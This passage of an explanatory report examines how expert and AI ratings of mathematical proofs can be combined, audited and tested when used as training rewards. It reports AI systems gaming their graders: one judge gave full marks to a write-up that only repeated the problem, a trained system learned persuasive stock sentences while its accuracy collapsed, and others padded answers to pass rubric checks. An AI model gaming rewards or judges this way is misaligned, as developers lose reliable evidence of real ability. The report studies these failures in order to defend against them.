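One experiment shows how combining different judges can help, although its judges were AI models, not mathematicians. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026) needed to grade olympiad proofs from 0 to 7. They tested three AI judges on 90 proofs that people had already graded.

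| AI judge | Correlation with human grades |
|---|---|
| Nemotron, one attempt | 0.563 |
| Nemotron, average of five attempts | 0.726 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.742 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.766 |
| Equal-weighted average of the three | 0.803 |

Running the same judge repeatedly reduced its noise, and adding different judges improved agreement a little further. That further gain is small for a sample of 90 proofs.

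Scores from Nemotron and the Gemini models still correlated at about 0.8, although Mahdavi and colleagues describe the judges as decorrelated. Much of that correlation comes from real differences in quality, which all the judges can partly detect. If the human grades are correct and the 0.8 applies to Nemotron's averaged scores on the same proofs, the judges' errors correlate at roughly 0.55, so Nemotron and one Gemini model together count as only 1.3 judges.

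A different judge can catch errors that repeated grading by one judge misses, but it doesn't always. Some of the write-ups contained no mathematics, only the problem statement repeated for tens of thousands of characters. Nemotron gave such write-ups 7 out of 7 on all five attempts, so averaging its attempts did not lower the score. In three published examples, Gemini 3.1 gave 0 each time, and Gemini 2.5 gave 0 twice and 4 once.

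Two of the three judges gave the empty write-up a zero, which brought its average score down to about 2.3. But the systems being graded averaged only about 1 point per proof, so the empty write-up still scored better than a typical honest attempt. The scores were used for evaluation, not as a reward. A system trained on them could have learned to write nothing, even with two of the three judges grading correctly.

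### Difference against competence

People with very different backgrounds from a specialist are often worse at judging the specialist's subject. Suppose each specialist's error has variance 1, and the errors of any two specialists have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging two specialists' ratings then reduces the error variance to 0.75. Replacing the second specialist with an outsider whose errors are unrelated to the first's does at least as well only if the outsider's error variance is at most 2. At 3, the outsider adds nothing, and above that the average is worse than the specialist's rating alone. Giving the outsider less weight when combining the ratings would help.

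This calculation may undervalue outsiders in training. A reward model fitted to thousands of ratings averages out random errors but learns systematic ones. If the outsider's extra errors are random, the developer can offset them by collecting more ratings, but that would not remove a bias the specialists share.

However, outsiders from different fields might all rely on confident prose and impressive citations, and their errors would then correlate. In experiments by Inglis and Mejia-Ramos, a famous name swayed mathematicians on the arguments they were uncertain about, and outsiders are uncertain more often.

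Only a handful of people may be able to check the proof of a narrow result, and many of them will have studied or written papers together. The simplest way to find them is to ask the problem's author, as First Proof did for its second batch. But authors tend to know people who think as they do, and these referees may share a view of which methods are natural and which steps need no proof. IMProofBench relies on authors even more heavily, since they grade the answers to their own problems. Its problems are also weighted towards algebraic geometry, the organisers' field.

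An editor could accept one referee suggested by the author, then choose another who has cited the relevant work but never written a paper with the author. A third referee could come from a neighbouring field and check only the parts that overlap with it. This referee could ask the specialists whether a cited theorem exists without asking what they think of the proof, which would prevent the mistake that IMProofBench's second graders made.

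A developer can choose raters from a wider range of fields to judge significance than to judge correctness. It may take a specialist to judge whether a lemma in a narrow field is true, but people outside that field are better placed to say whether they would ever use it.

### Rotating the raters

If the same few mathematicians rate a system throughout training, the system can adapt to their tastes. They may like abstract formulations, for example, or trust any proof that begins with a worked example. Rotation replaces some or all of the raters after each round, so a habit that pleases only one group stops earning extra reward when that group leaves.

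On average, rotation gives the system much the same incentive as a mixed panel. A feature that only one of two groups likes earns extra reward in half of the rounds if the groups alternate, and from half of the raters if they rate together. But rotation lets the training run use more raters without more readings of each proof. It also makes it harder for a rater to recognise the system's style, which helps to preserve blinding.

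It can also reveal adaptation if both groups rate outputs from before and after a round of training. The following ratings are invented for illustration.

| Raters | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group whose ratings the system was trained on | 5.0 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| New group | 4.6 | 5.3 | 0.7 |

The new group is stricter, but this lowers both of its ratings and cancels out of the gain. The remaining difference of 0.8 suggests that over half of the apparent improvement reflects the first group's tastes. This check requires extra readings. A held-out panel, whose ratings never enter training, is a more rigorous version of the same check.

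Rotating raters works poorly if the reward model keeps learning from former raters' ratings, because their tastes still affect the reward. The developer can give old ratings less weight, but then has fewer ratings to learn from. New raters also need time to learn the scale, and they won't know how the system usually games the ratings. A referee who has caught the same false citation three times will look for it in the next proof. It therefore makes sense to replace only part of the panel at a time and to give new raters a list of known faults.

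The number of competent raters limits how much rotation can help. If only 12 mathematicians can judge a narrow subject, and they take turns in four groups of three, a run of 20 rounds will use each group five times. By then the system will have had a chance to adapt to all of them. Rotation also doesn't correct a bias that all 12 share.

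## How should ratings be combined when raters disagree?

Several mathematicians rate each output, but training requires a single reward. The rule for combining their ratings determines how much reward the system loses when they disagree, and so whether it learns to avoid outputs they disagree about.

Suppose five mathematicians rate two works from 0 to 10. Work X gets 8, 8, 8, 2 and 2, and work Y gets 6, 6, 6, 5 and 5. Both average 5.6.

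| Rule | What it does | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Adds the ratings and divides by their number | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Median | Takes the middle rating | 8 | 6 |
| Minimum | Takes the lowest rating | 2 | 5 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | Subtracts a measure of the spread | 2.7 | 5.1 |
| Majority, with a pass mark of 7 | Passes the work if most raters do | Pass | Fail |
| Unanimity, with a pass mark of 5 | Passes the work if every rater does | Fail | Pass |

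The median and the majority rule favour X, while the minimum, the spread penalty and unanimity favour Y. The results in the last two rows also depend on the pass mark. If it is 6, both works pass by majority and neither passes unanimously.

Some of these rules have odd side effects. The minimum tends to fall as more people rate a work, so a proof with ten raters is at a disadvantage against one with three. A penalty for spread can lower a work's score when one rater gives it a higher rating. If five raters all give a work 5, the mean minus one standard deviation is 5, but if one of them gives it 8 instead, the result drops to 4.4. The median avoids both problems, but it would give X the same score if the two low ratings were zeros.

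### What a split verdict means

We can't tell from the ratings alone whether X is a persuasive but flawed proof in which two raters found the gap, or an original and correct proof that two raters misjudged.

In the earlier example of fault-finding referees, 70% of proofs are sound, and each referee independently rejects 60% of flawed proofs and 10% of sound ones. If three of five referees accept a proof and two reject it, the chance that it is sound falls from 70% to 42%. But if referees instead reject 30% of sound proofs that use an unusual method, the same split raises the chance that such a proof is sound from 70% to 76%.

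No rule that uses only the five numbers can treat both cases correctly. The organiser needs more information, such as the raters' records, their predictions about one another or their reasons.

### Giving more weight to reliable raters

Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method for weighting raters in 1979, using doctors' assessments of patients as their example. It needs no answer key and works by repetition:

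1. Take the majority verdict on each item as a first guess at the truth.
2. Estimate how often each rater errs, judged against that guess.
3. Recalculate the verdicts, giving more weight to raters with lower error rates.
4. Repeat until the estimates stop changing.

For pass-or-fail verdicts, if each rater is as accurate on good work as on bad, a rater who is right with probability p gets a weight of log(p / (1 − p)). The weight is 2.20 for a rater who is right 90% of the time and 0.41 for one who is right 60% of the time, so the better rater can outvote five of the weaker ones.

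The basic method assumes that raters err independently and that each rater is equally reliable on every item. Shared bias breaks the first assumption. If most of a panel trusts confident prose and one member checks the calculations, the checker will often disagree with the majority, and the method may judge the checker the least reliable rater. If X's two critics had often disagreed with the majority for this reason, the method would move X's score towards 8. Measuring reliability on planted errors avoids this problem because the organiser knows the right answers.

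Reliability is also hard to estimate from a few ratings. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimated it for people who compared chatbot responses. In one dataset, most people scored between 0.5 and 0.8, and the few below 0.4 were mainly people who had labelled very few items. In First Proof's second batch, each referee saw at most four solutions. A referee who is right 80% of the time has a 41% chance of judging all four correctly, and one who is right 60% of the time has a 13% chance.

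It is also hard to decide which raters are "bad" enough to remove. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how inconsistent people were in a dataset of judgments about harm, and found a continuous range with no separate groups of good and bad raters. An organiser should therefore weight raters nearly equally at first and change the weights only as evidence accumulates.

### Paying raters without an answer key

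An organiser can pay raters in a way that encourages honesty, instead of reweighting their ratings afterwards. In peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, a rater's payment depends on how well their report predicts another rater's report.

Suppose raters pass 70% of proofs. When one rater passes a proof, a second passes it 85% of the time, but only 35% of the time when the first fails it. The organiser treats a "pass" as a forecast that the second rater has an 85% chance of passing the proof, and a "fail" as a forecast of 35%, then applies the Brier penalty. A typical rater who thinks the proof is good expects a penalty of 0.13 for saying so and 0.38 for lying.

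This requires the organiser to know those percentages, and raters to share the same expectations and believe the others are honest. A rater who has found a subtle gap may expect 80% of colleagues to miss it. That rater would then expect a penalty of 0.36 for an honest "fail" but only 0.16 for a dishonest "pass", so the payment discourages the report the organiser most needs. If all raters passed everything without reading it, each would incur a penalty of about 0.02, compared with an average of 0.16 for honest raters.

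The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, deals better with informed minorities. Each rater gives a verdict and predicts what share of the other raters will give each verdict. Part of the payment rewards accurate predictions, and the rest is

log(actual share giving the verdict / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. A verdict therefore earns more when it is more common than people expected. Prelec and colleagues later used the same idea to choose answers. Many people think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and expect others to agree. Those who know that it is Harrisburg expect to be in the minority, so "Harrisburg" turns out to be more popular than predicted.

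In principle, this could distinguish the two explanations for X. If X hides a gap, the three raters who missed the gap expect nearly everyone to accept X, and the two who found it expect many others to miss it. Rejection is then more common than predicted. If X is sound but unusual, the three who understood it may expect colleagues to reject it, so acceptance is more common than predicted.

The theory assumes a large group whose members share the same background beliefs and treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. In a panel of five, each person has 20% of the vote. Specialists may also know one another's tastes well enough to predict verdicts for reasons unrelated to the proof. Still, the predictions are easy to collect, and an organiser could use them to decide which proofs to recheck without basing payment on them.

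### Keeping the disagreement in the reward model

Even if an organiser keeps all five ratings, a reward model that outputs a single number can lose the disagreement. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied reward models that learn from comparisons of pairs of outputs. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but that the model isn't given, such as the rater's identity or the quality they had in mind.

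Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the usual method of training on comparisons ranks outputs by a voting rule called the Borda count, which is the average probability that raters prefer an output to the alternatives. This ignores how strongly they prefer it. If the same five mathematicians compare X with Y, and their ratings are listed in the same order for both, X wins by three votes to two. X would still win if its two critics had given it 0, even though its mean would be 4.8 and Y's 5.6. The Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences, such as by ranking a favourite's closest rival last. The same paper shows that no method can always recover the order of the average ratings from comparisons alone, so a developer who cares about strength of opinion has to collect scores.

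Distributional preference learning predicts a range of possible scores for each output instead of a single score. One version predicts a mean and a standard deviation, and another predicts a probability for each of several score levels. The developer can then use a low point in the range as the reward, rather than the middle.

One experiment tested this on comparisons of chatbot responses, half made for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. A standard reward model preferred a harmful response to a safe one on 25.1% of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. A distributional model that scored each response by the 1st percentile of its predicted range did so on 13.4%. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66.2%, slightly lower than the standard model's 68.2%. The raters were not judging mathematics, and the experiment tested only the reward models, not a system trained against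 them.

Predicting only a mean and a standard deviation would describe X badly, because a normal curve fitted to its ratings peaks at 5.6, a score nobody gave. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that people's disagreements in two datasets often formed clusters or opposing camps. Its reward model can predict a distribution with several peaks, and did so more often when people disagreed more.

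Such predictions are still imprecise. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) found that models predicted higher variance for items on which people disagreed more, but the predictions bunched in the middle. If a model predicted standard deviations of 2.0 for X and 1.2 for Y, instead of the true 2.9 and 0.5, a penalty of one standard deviation would separate them by 0.8 points instead of about 2.4. The penalty would be too small for contested work and too large for work that raters agreed about. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) presents a model that also predicts a mean and a standard deviation, with two fixed reference points intended to improve the predictions.

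### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same output. Disagreement between these models is different from disagreement between raters. Five reward models trained on the mathematicians' average ratings might all give X exactly 5.6, because the averages don't show that the mathematicians disagreed. When the models do disagree, it is usually because their training data had too few similar examples to determine the score.

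*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reported encouraging early results. The researchers trained five reward models on the same data with different random starting points, then compared combining their scores by the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. As in the study by Gao and colleagues, a larger reward model stood in for people, but in some runs the researchers mislabelled a quarter of the training comparisons to imitate human disagreement. For each prompt, they selected the answer with the highest combined score from up to 12,500 candidates. With the minimum or the variance penalty, the larger model's score never fell as the number of candidates grew, but with the mean it fell when the training comparisons were mislabelled.

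Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a more cautious conclusion using comparisons made by people. In a summarisation task, a larger AI reward model rated summaries selected by a single reward model above the original system's in 85.3% of cases. This rose to 87.3% when the summaries were selected by an ensemble whose members differed only in their final training, and to 90% when the members also had separate initial training. The rule for combining the members' scores mattered little. They judged taking the minimum score to be worse overall, whereas *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) favoured it.

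Eisenstein and colleagues also found errors that every reward model in the ensemble shared. About 8% of the answers in their chatbot data were formatted as lists, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the chatbot's answers were. Summaries doubled in length. Every reward model gave higher scores to lists and longer summaries, so no rule for combining the scores could remove the error.

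*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains when averaging rewards helps. The closer the average reward is to the true reward on the original system's outputs, the more of the apparent gain from training is real. Averaging brings it closer only when the errors in the individual rewards cancel.

Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share. For example, Y's ratings fit a work of quality 5.6 that the raters judged about right, but they fit a work of quality 2.6 equally well if everyone overrated it by 3 points. The ratings and the disagreement are identical in both cases, so no calculation on them can tell the two apart.

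Low disagreement can therefore be misleading. Suppose the five judges on one panel share an error with variance 1, and each also makes an independent error with variance 0.25. The five judges on a second panel share no error, but each makes an independent error with variance 4. The variance among the second panel's ratings is 16 times as large, but their average is more accurate, with an error variance of 0.8 compared with 1.05 for the first panel.

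Finding an error that all the raters share requires outside evidence, such as a formal proof. Afrin and Shihab warn that a single stronger judge is not enough, because that judge's own mistakes cannot be distinguished from an error shared by the panel. Two outside checks that err independently, such as a formal verifier and a separate expert, can solve this problem.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a system on school mathematics problems by asking an AI evaluator whether each answer was correct. Accuracy rose at first, then collapsed while the reward kept increasing. The system had learned to write sentences such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging four different evaluators made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse, because the evaluators shared errors and the system found patterns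 that most of them approved.

Giving a single evaluator the true answers to 1% of the problems largely prevented the collapse. That evaluator was the system itself, so the true answers may have worked partly by changing how it judged the other problems. A few formally checked proofs might do less to change how a human panel judges.

### Majority and unanimity among AI judges

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, August 2026) directly compares majority and unanimity. Three inexpensive AI judges marked the 1,000 olympiad solutions that Luong and colleagues had released with human grades. Each judge also saw a correct solution. Grayzel then repeated the test on ProofBench, Ma and colleagues' collection of 435 proofs. The counts below follow from the published rates and treat a human grade of 6 or 7 out of 7 as a pass.

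| Proofs | Rule | Passed, but humans failed them | Failed, but humans passed them | Agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 olympiad solutions | Majority | 107 | 30 | 86.3% |
| 1,000 olympiad solutions | Unanimity | 45 | 76 | 87.9% |
| ProofBench | Majority | 21 | 17 | 91.3% |
| ProofBench | Unanimity | 7 | 39 | 89.4% |

On the olympiad solutions, human graders had also passed 85.5% of the proofs that passed under the unanimity rule, compared with 74.4% of those that passed under the majority rule. But the unanimity rule passed only 77.7% of the proofs that human graders had passed, while the majority rule passed 91.2%. The difference in overall agreement with the human graders was small enough to be due to chance. Grayzel had predicted that unanimity would outperform the majority rule outright on 600 solutions set aside to test this, but it didn't.

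Requiring unanimous approval lets the strictest judge decide the outcome. In one panel of three, one judge tended to mark low and another high, and removing the generous judge changed the verdict on only one solution in 1,000. A unanimous panel of three may therefore give nearly the same verdicts as its strictest judge alone, at greater cost.

The results support requiring all three judges to accept a proof when accepting a wrong proof does more harm than rejecting a right one, which is usually true in training. But nobody trained a system against these judges, and a system that learned what all three overlook could get flawed proofs accepted unanimously.

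The best rule also depends on what the developer wants from the scores. Ma and colleagues ran one AI grader five times on each proof. The mean of the five scores gave the ranking closest to the experts', while the median came within one point of the expert's score more often (77.7%, compared with 69.7% for the mean). The mean therefore suits training that rewards an output for beating others, because that training depends on the ranking. However, all five scores came from the same grader, so the rules were mostly removing noise.

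### How grading projects settle disputes

People who grade proofs rarely use a formula to settle disagreements. In ProofBench, more than one expert graded 41% of the solutions, and the experts settled their differences by discussion. Disagreement couldn't appear in the other 59%, which had one grader each. When experts discuss a proof, one may point out something the others missed. However, the agreed score doesn't show whether everyone accepted it at once or one person gave way. A reward model trained only on agreed scores would treat a 5 that graders disputed the same as a 5 they all accepted immediately.

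In *QEDBENCH*, a third expert settled disagreements between the first two. For pass-or-fail verdicts, a third expert who judges independently gives the same result as a majority vote of three, with less reading. If each expert is right 80% of the time, the first two disagree on 32% of proofs, so each proof needs 2.32 readings on average instead of 3. But the final score omits the dissenting expert's verdict and reasons. *QEDBENCH* also concedes that its grading may undercount valid proofs that take a non-standard approach. A third expert with the same training as the others may confirm that mistake.

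First Proof published its referees' reports, so outsiders can see the objections behind each verdict. A developer who used only the verdicts would lose those objections.

Some disputes come from the grading scale. Grayzel told the AI judges to choose from 0, 1, 6 and 7. Of the 45 proofs that all the judges passed but humans failed, humans had given 32 a grade of 4 or 5, which the judges were not supposed to give. Grayzel also asked a stronger AI model to mark 40 disputed proofs without seeing the earlier grades. It agreed with the human in 22 cases and with the judges in 18. Its decisions often depended on standards, such as whether a solution may cite a classical theorem without proof. A written rule settles such a question for later proofs, which another vote doesn't do.

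### Reviewing disputed work instead of penalising it

A penalty for disagreement, like a veto, hurts unusual work more than ordinary work. The referees in the table are again those who reject 10% of sound standard proofs, 30% of sound unusual ones and 60% of flawed ones. In the last row, the organiser accepts or rejects a proof when all three referees agree and sends every split verdict to an expert. The expert accepts 80% of the sound proofs and 5% of the flawed ones.

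| Rule for three referees | Sound standard proofs accepted | Sound unusual proofs accepted | Flawed proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 97% | 78% | 35% |
| Unanimity | 73% | 34% | 6% |
| Expert review of every split | 94% | 85% | 10% |

Under unanimity, a sound unusual proof is less than half as likely to pass as a sound standard one. Expert review nearly closes that gap and still stops most flawed proofs, but it takes a lot of expert time. If 30% of proofs are flawed and a tenth of the sound ones are unusual, 43% of all proofs go to the expert. The figures also assume that the expert judges unfamiliar methods as well as familiar ones. If the expert accepted only half of the sound unusual proofs they reviewed, 66% of all sound unusual proofs would pass, fewer than under the majority rule but nearly twice as many as under unanimity.

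When raters disagree about correctness, the reviewer should start with the objection. If X's two critics can name a step they think fails, the reviewer can check that step and rate X low or high depending on the result. The system would learn more from either rating than from a compromise of 5.6. If the critics can't name a step, they may have rated X low only because they are unfamiliar with the method.

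While the review is under way, the developer can leave the disputed proof out of training rather than give it a provisional zero. A zero would count against the proof, because many training methods, including the one that Rentschler and Roberts used, compare each output's reward with the average for several attempts at the same problem. But the undisputed attempts would still gain reward, so the system would gradually drift towards work that raters are less likely to dispute, unless the reviews were completed and their results used in training.

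Disagreement about significance should be handled differently, because both sides may be right. A theorem may be essential to one field and useless to another, and using the minimum rating would train the system to avoid such theorems. The mean gives some credit for strong interest from a few people. A developer can be stricter about correctness than about significance if the raters scored the two separately.

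A reviewer who saw only disputed work would miss Y. Its five raters nearly agree, but they may all have trusted the same misleading paragraph. The organiser should therefore also send the reviewer a random sample of undisputed work, without saying which proofs were disputed.

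## Can a training run afford such ratings, and how would one test them?

Second referees, held-out panels and expert reviews of split verdicts all take expert time, and training uses a great many ratings. First Proof's second batch gives a rough estimate of how long careful ratings take. Its 30 referees met for two days and assessed 39 solutions, an average of at most 60 / 39, or about 1.5, referee-days per solution. At that rate, 10,000 ratings would take about 15,400 referee-days, or 67 years of one person's work at 230 days a year.

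The estimate assumes that every referee spent both days refereeing and did no more afterwards. Abouzaid and colleagues date the grading to 4–8 June, so some referees may have finished their reports at home, which would make the true figure higher. The estimate also leaves out the editors' time. A "rating" here is the editors' single verdict, based on two or three reports, so each report took between half and three-quarters of a day. The third batch had 30 reviewers working for two days on at most 45 solutions, which gives a similar figure of about 1.3 days per solution.

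Competition proofs take far less time to rate. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) reports that 13 judges graded 5,062 AI-written proofs in four weeks. If all of them worked full time, five days a week, each judge graded about 19 proofs a day, and at that rate 10,000 ratings would take one person a little over two years. But their task was easier, because about 84% of the problems were at high-school level, an official solution was often available, and the judges only had to mark each proof correct or incorrect and briefly say why.

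Neither pace is fast enough for people to rate every output. To train QED-Nano, Qu and colleagues had an AI model grade 1,024 proofs in every batch, made up of 16 attempts at each of 64 problems. Ten thousand ratings would cover about ten batches. The 13 competition judges would need about four working days to rate each batch, and First Proof's 30 referees would need more than ten weeks.

### How many ratings a reward model needs

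A developer can instead fit a reward model to a limited set of ratings. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Beyond that point more data helped, but a later result suggests that it helps slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find in theory and in experiments that the improvement from training grows roughly in proportion to

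√min(log M, K)

Here M is the number of comparisons that the reward model learned from, and K is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far training has moved the system's outputs from the original system's. When K is larger than log M, further training no longer helps, because the ratings contain too little information to guide it.

If M is the limiting factor, collecting ten times as many comparisons raises the improvement by only about 12%. Halving the number of comparisons from 10,000 to 5,000 lowers it by about 4%, or by about 8% if only one comparison in a hundred is relevant to any given problem. A protocol that takes twice as long per rating may therefore be worthwhile, provided that well over 2,000 comparisons remain.

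This is an extrapolation, because Aouad and colleagues used a large AI reward model instead of human raters, and their prompts covered many topics besides mathematics. Their formula also accounts for random errors in the comparisons but not for errors shared by all raters, which collecting more ratings would not remove.

### Screening out bad proofs

Cheap AI judges can reject the worst proofs before an expert sees them. Grayzel paid about $0.0016 per proof for one open-weight judge and $0.16 for a leading commercial one, at May 2026 prices. Of the 1,000 olympiad solutions in his test, a majority of three cheap judges passed 418. An expert who read only those would have 58% less to read but would miss 30 of the 341 solutions that human graders had passed. The same reduction would cut First Proof's 67 years to 28.

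Screening would probably work less well on research-level problems. Grayzel's judges could see a correct solution to each problem, but a developer doesn't have one for an open problem. Ma and colleagues tested six AI models as graders. Without a reference solution or marking scheme, all six were too generous, by an average of 0.9 to 2.6 points out of 7. With both, the best model had almost no average bias.

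Screening also changes what the system learns. If the screen wrongly rejects a style of proof, no expert ever sees that style, and training removes it. An organiser can detect this by sending experts a random sample of the rejected proofs.

### Turning expert scores into a verifier

The team behind DeepSeekMath-V2 stretched expert time further by replacing most of it with a trained verifier. Shao and colleagues started from 17,503 competition problems and had a model write and repeatedly revise proofs. Experts scored a random sample as 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for sound reasoning with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw. The verifier then learned to list a proof's faults and predict the expert's score s. Its reward for a prediction s′ was

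1 − |s′ − s|

so predicting 1 for a proof that experts had scored 0.5 earned half the reward.

To discourage invented faults, the team multiplied this reward by a score from the meta-verifier, the model it had trained to check the verifier's criticisms. The average quality score of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier predicted proof scores as accurately as before. But the meta-verifier produced those quality scores, so they would not reveal a kind of false criticism that it failed to recognise.

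The proof writer earned 76% of its reward for the proof and 24% for accurately assessing its own work. For a worthless proof, it could earn up to 0.24 by admitting the flaws and nothing by claiming the proof was complete. This gives a developer some protection without using expert time, because referees have fewer gaps to find when the system points out its own.

As the proofs became harder to check, the team had the verifier analyse each one many times and the meta-verifier check every reported fault. A proof got the lowest score that enough valid criticisms supported, or a 1 if there were no valid criticisms. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts, and in the last two rounds it used no human labels. If every analysis misses a proof's flaw, the proof gets a 1, and the next verifier learns from that score. Experts would not catch the flaw either, because they would see only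 the unclear cases.

### AI notes for human graders

AI models can also help experts work faster. After the Open Proof Corpus judges had graded several hundred proofs, the organisers began giving them notes written by OpenAI's o4-mini. The notes summarised each proof and pointed out possible gaps, but gave no verdict. The judges said the notes made them faster and better at finding errors.

Dekoninck and colleagues tested whether the notes biased the judges. They also had o4-mini grade proofs and compared how often it agreed with the judges before and after the notes appeared. They found no significant difference and concluded that the notes had introduced no bias.

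The conclusion is stronger than the test allows. If the judges had graded 400 proofs beforehand and agreed with o4-mini on 85% of them, a change of less than about 4 percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed. The organisers also changed the mix of problems during the project to adjust its difficulty. And if the notes had helped judges catch many of the errors that o4-mini flagged, agreement should have risen, so the result gives little support to the judges' own impression either. A better test would give the notes to a random half of the judges and count how many planted errors each half caught.

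The organisers did withhold the notes when an AI judge had selected the best of several proofs. A developer should do the same in training, because a system trained against an AI judge tends to produce flaws that the judge misses, and its notes would direct the expert's attention away from those flaws.

Even experienced judges overlook errors. Two judges graded about 10% of the corpus and agreed on 90.4% of those proofs. Dekoninck and colleagues report that most disagreements arose because one judge had missed an error, and they calculate from the agreement rate that each judge errs about 5% of the time. This calculation assumes that the judges make mistakes independently. If they tend to miss the same errors, the true rate could be higher, because an error that both miss counts as agreement.

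### Random audits

In an audit, an expert carefully rereads a small share of outputs, and the developer penalises any trick the expert finds. If auditors read 2% of outputs and catch 80% of the tricks in them, they catch 1.6% of all tricks. A trick that raises the reward by g then lowers the average reward only if the penalty exceeds g / 0.016, or 62.5 times the gain.

| Share of outputs audited | Break-even penalty, as a multiple of the gain | Referee-years per 10,000 outputs, at First Proof's rate |
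|---|---|---|
| 2% | 62.5 | 1.3 |
| 10% | 12.5 | 6.7 |
| 20% | 6.25 | 13 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 33 |

Knowing these odds might deter a person, but a system in training learns only from the rewards it receives, and nearly all of them favour the trick. At the break-even point, the penalty averages g per use with a standard deviation of almost 8g, so the average may take hundreds of uses to become visible. Each penalty also changes the system far more than an ordinary reward does.

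The training method can make this worse. QED-Nano's method, GRPO, compares the 16 attempts at a problem. Suppose the attempts are equally good and eight of them use the trick. The auditors catch none of the eight in 88% of such groups, and training reinforces them all. They catch one in most of the other groups. The penalty for that one lowers the group's average so much that the seven uncaught attempts score well above it, so training reinforces those too.

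Standard GRPO also divides each score by the group's standard deviation. With 16 attempts, this limits the effect of a single penalty, however large, to about 3.9 standard deviations. In this example, the average push towards the trick falls only from 1 to about 0.85, so a penalty that looks sufficient would barely slow the gaming.

Mistaken penalties add to the instability. If a tenth of the outputs use the trick and auditors wrongly accuse 1% of the honest ones, about one penalty in ten falls on an honest proof.

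Audits are more useful for detecting tricks than for punishing them. If 1% of outputs use a trick, 200 audits have an 80% chance of catching it. The developer can then correct the reward model so that no output earns a higher reward by using the trick, and resume training from an earlier version, as the LongCat-Flash-Prover team did when it found fake proofs.

Some audits must use a random sample of responses. *OPD Before RL* searched for phrases in which a response claimed to meet the marking criteria, then regraded those responses. This takes little work but finds only tricks that somebody already knows about. Checking only the cases where AI judges disagree also misses errors, because judges can agree on a wrong verdict. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which tests whether AI agents take shortcuts planted in machine-learning tasks, two AI judges agreed on 93.6% of runs. People checked a few mostly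 difficult cases. Among the 23 of these where the judges agreed, their verdict matched the person's in 18. Because the checked cases were chosen mostly for difficulty, they can't show how common such errors are across all runs.

### How overoptimisation experiments work

The protections could fail in ways that can't be predicted by arithmetic, so a developer would need to test them by training systems against them. Gao and colleagues provided a template for such a test in 2022. They optimised systems against small reward models, trained on up to 90,000 comparisons, and tracked how a large "gold" reward model scored the results. They used the gold model in place of people because human ratings would have cost too much.

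The researchers measured optimisation pressure by d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed the curve

d(α − βd)

where α describes the early benefit and β how quickly the errors catch up. The score peaks at d = α / 2β and then falls. They fitted the curve using n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve with log d in place of the last d. Larger reward models and more data raised the gold score.

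*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later reported the same pattern for methods that learn directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the test that mathematicians' ratings need, although it studied medicine and science and all its judges were AI models. The researchers trained systems against a weak or a strong AI verifier that marked answers against a list of criteria. Every 25 training steps, a panel of three leading models marked the same answers against the same list. The researchers then measured how often all three models rejected a criterion that the verifier had newly marked as met.

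| Field and verifier | Share of new credit that the panel rejected |
|---|---|
| Medicine, weak | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, strong | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science, strong | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

The stronger verifier prevented the rise, but the system still found a weakness in the criteria. On the medical questions, panel members who used the list preferred the trained system's answers on 85.8% of prompts. When they judged overall quality without the list, they preferred the original system's answers on 78.4%. About 90% of the marks rewarded an answer for including something, and the trained system wrote longer answers with more false claims. A held-out panel of mathematicians should therefore judge overall quality without a list, as well as fill in the form the training raters used.

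### A test with mathematicians

A direct test would start several training runs from the same system, one with ordinary ratings and one for each protection. Every run should get the same number of expert hours, so a slower protocol produces fewer ratings. The experimenters would then increase the optimization pressure in stages, for example by choosing the best of 4, 16 and 256 proofs and finally by reinforcement learning.

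At each stage, a held-out panel with at least twice the usual time would rate a sample of proofs without knowing which run or stage they came from. Raters following the protocol would rate the same proofs afresh. Having both sets of ratings would make it possible to tell whether the system has gamed the reward model or the raters.

| Reward model's score | Fresh ratings under the protocol | Held-out panel's ratings | Likely explanation |
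|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rise | Rise | The mathematics has improved |
| Rises | Stay flat or fall | Stay flat or fall | The system has gamed the reward model |
| Rises | Rise | Stay flat or fall | The system has gamed the raters |

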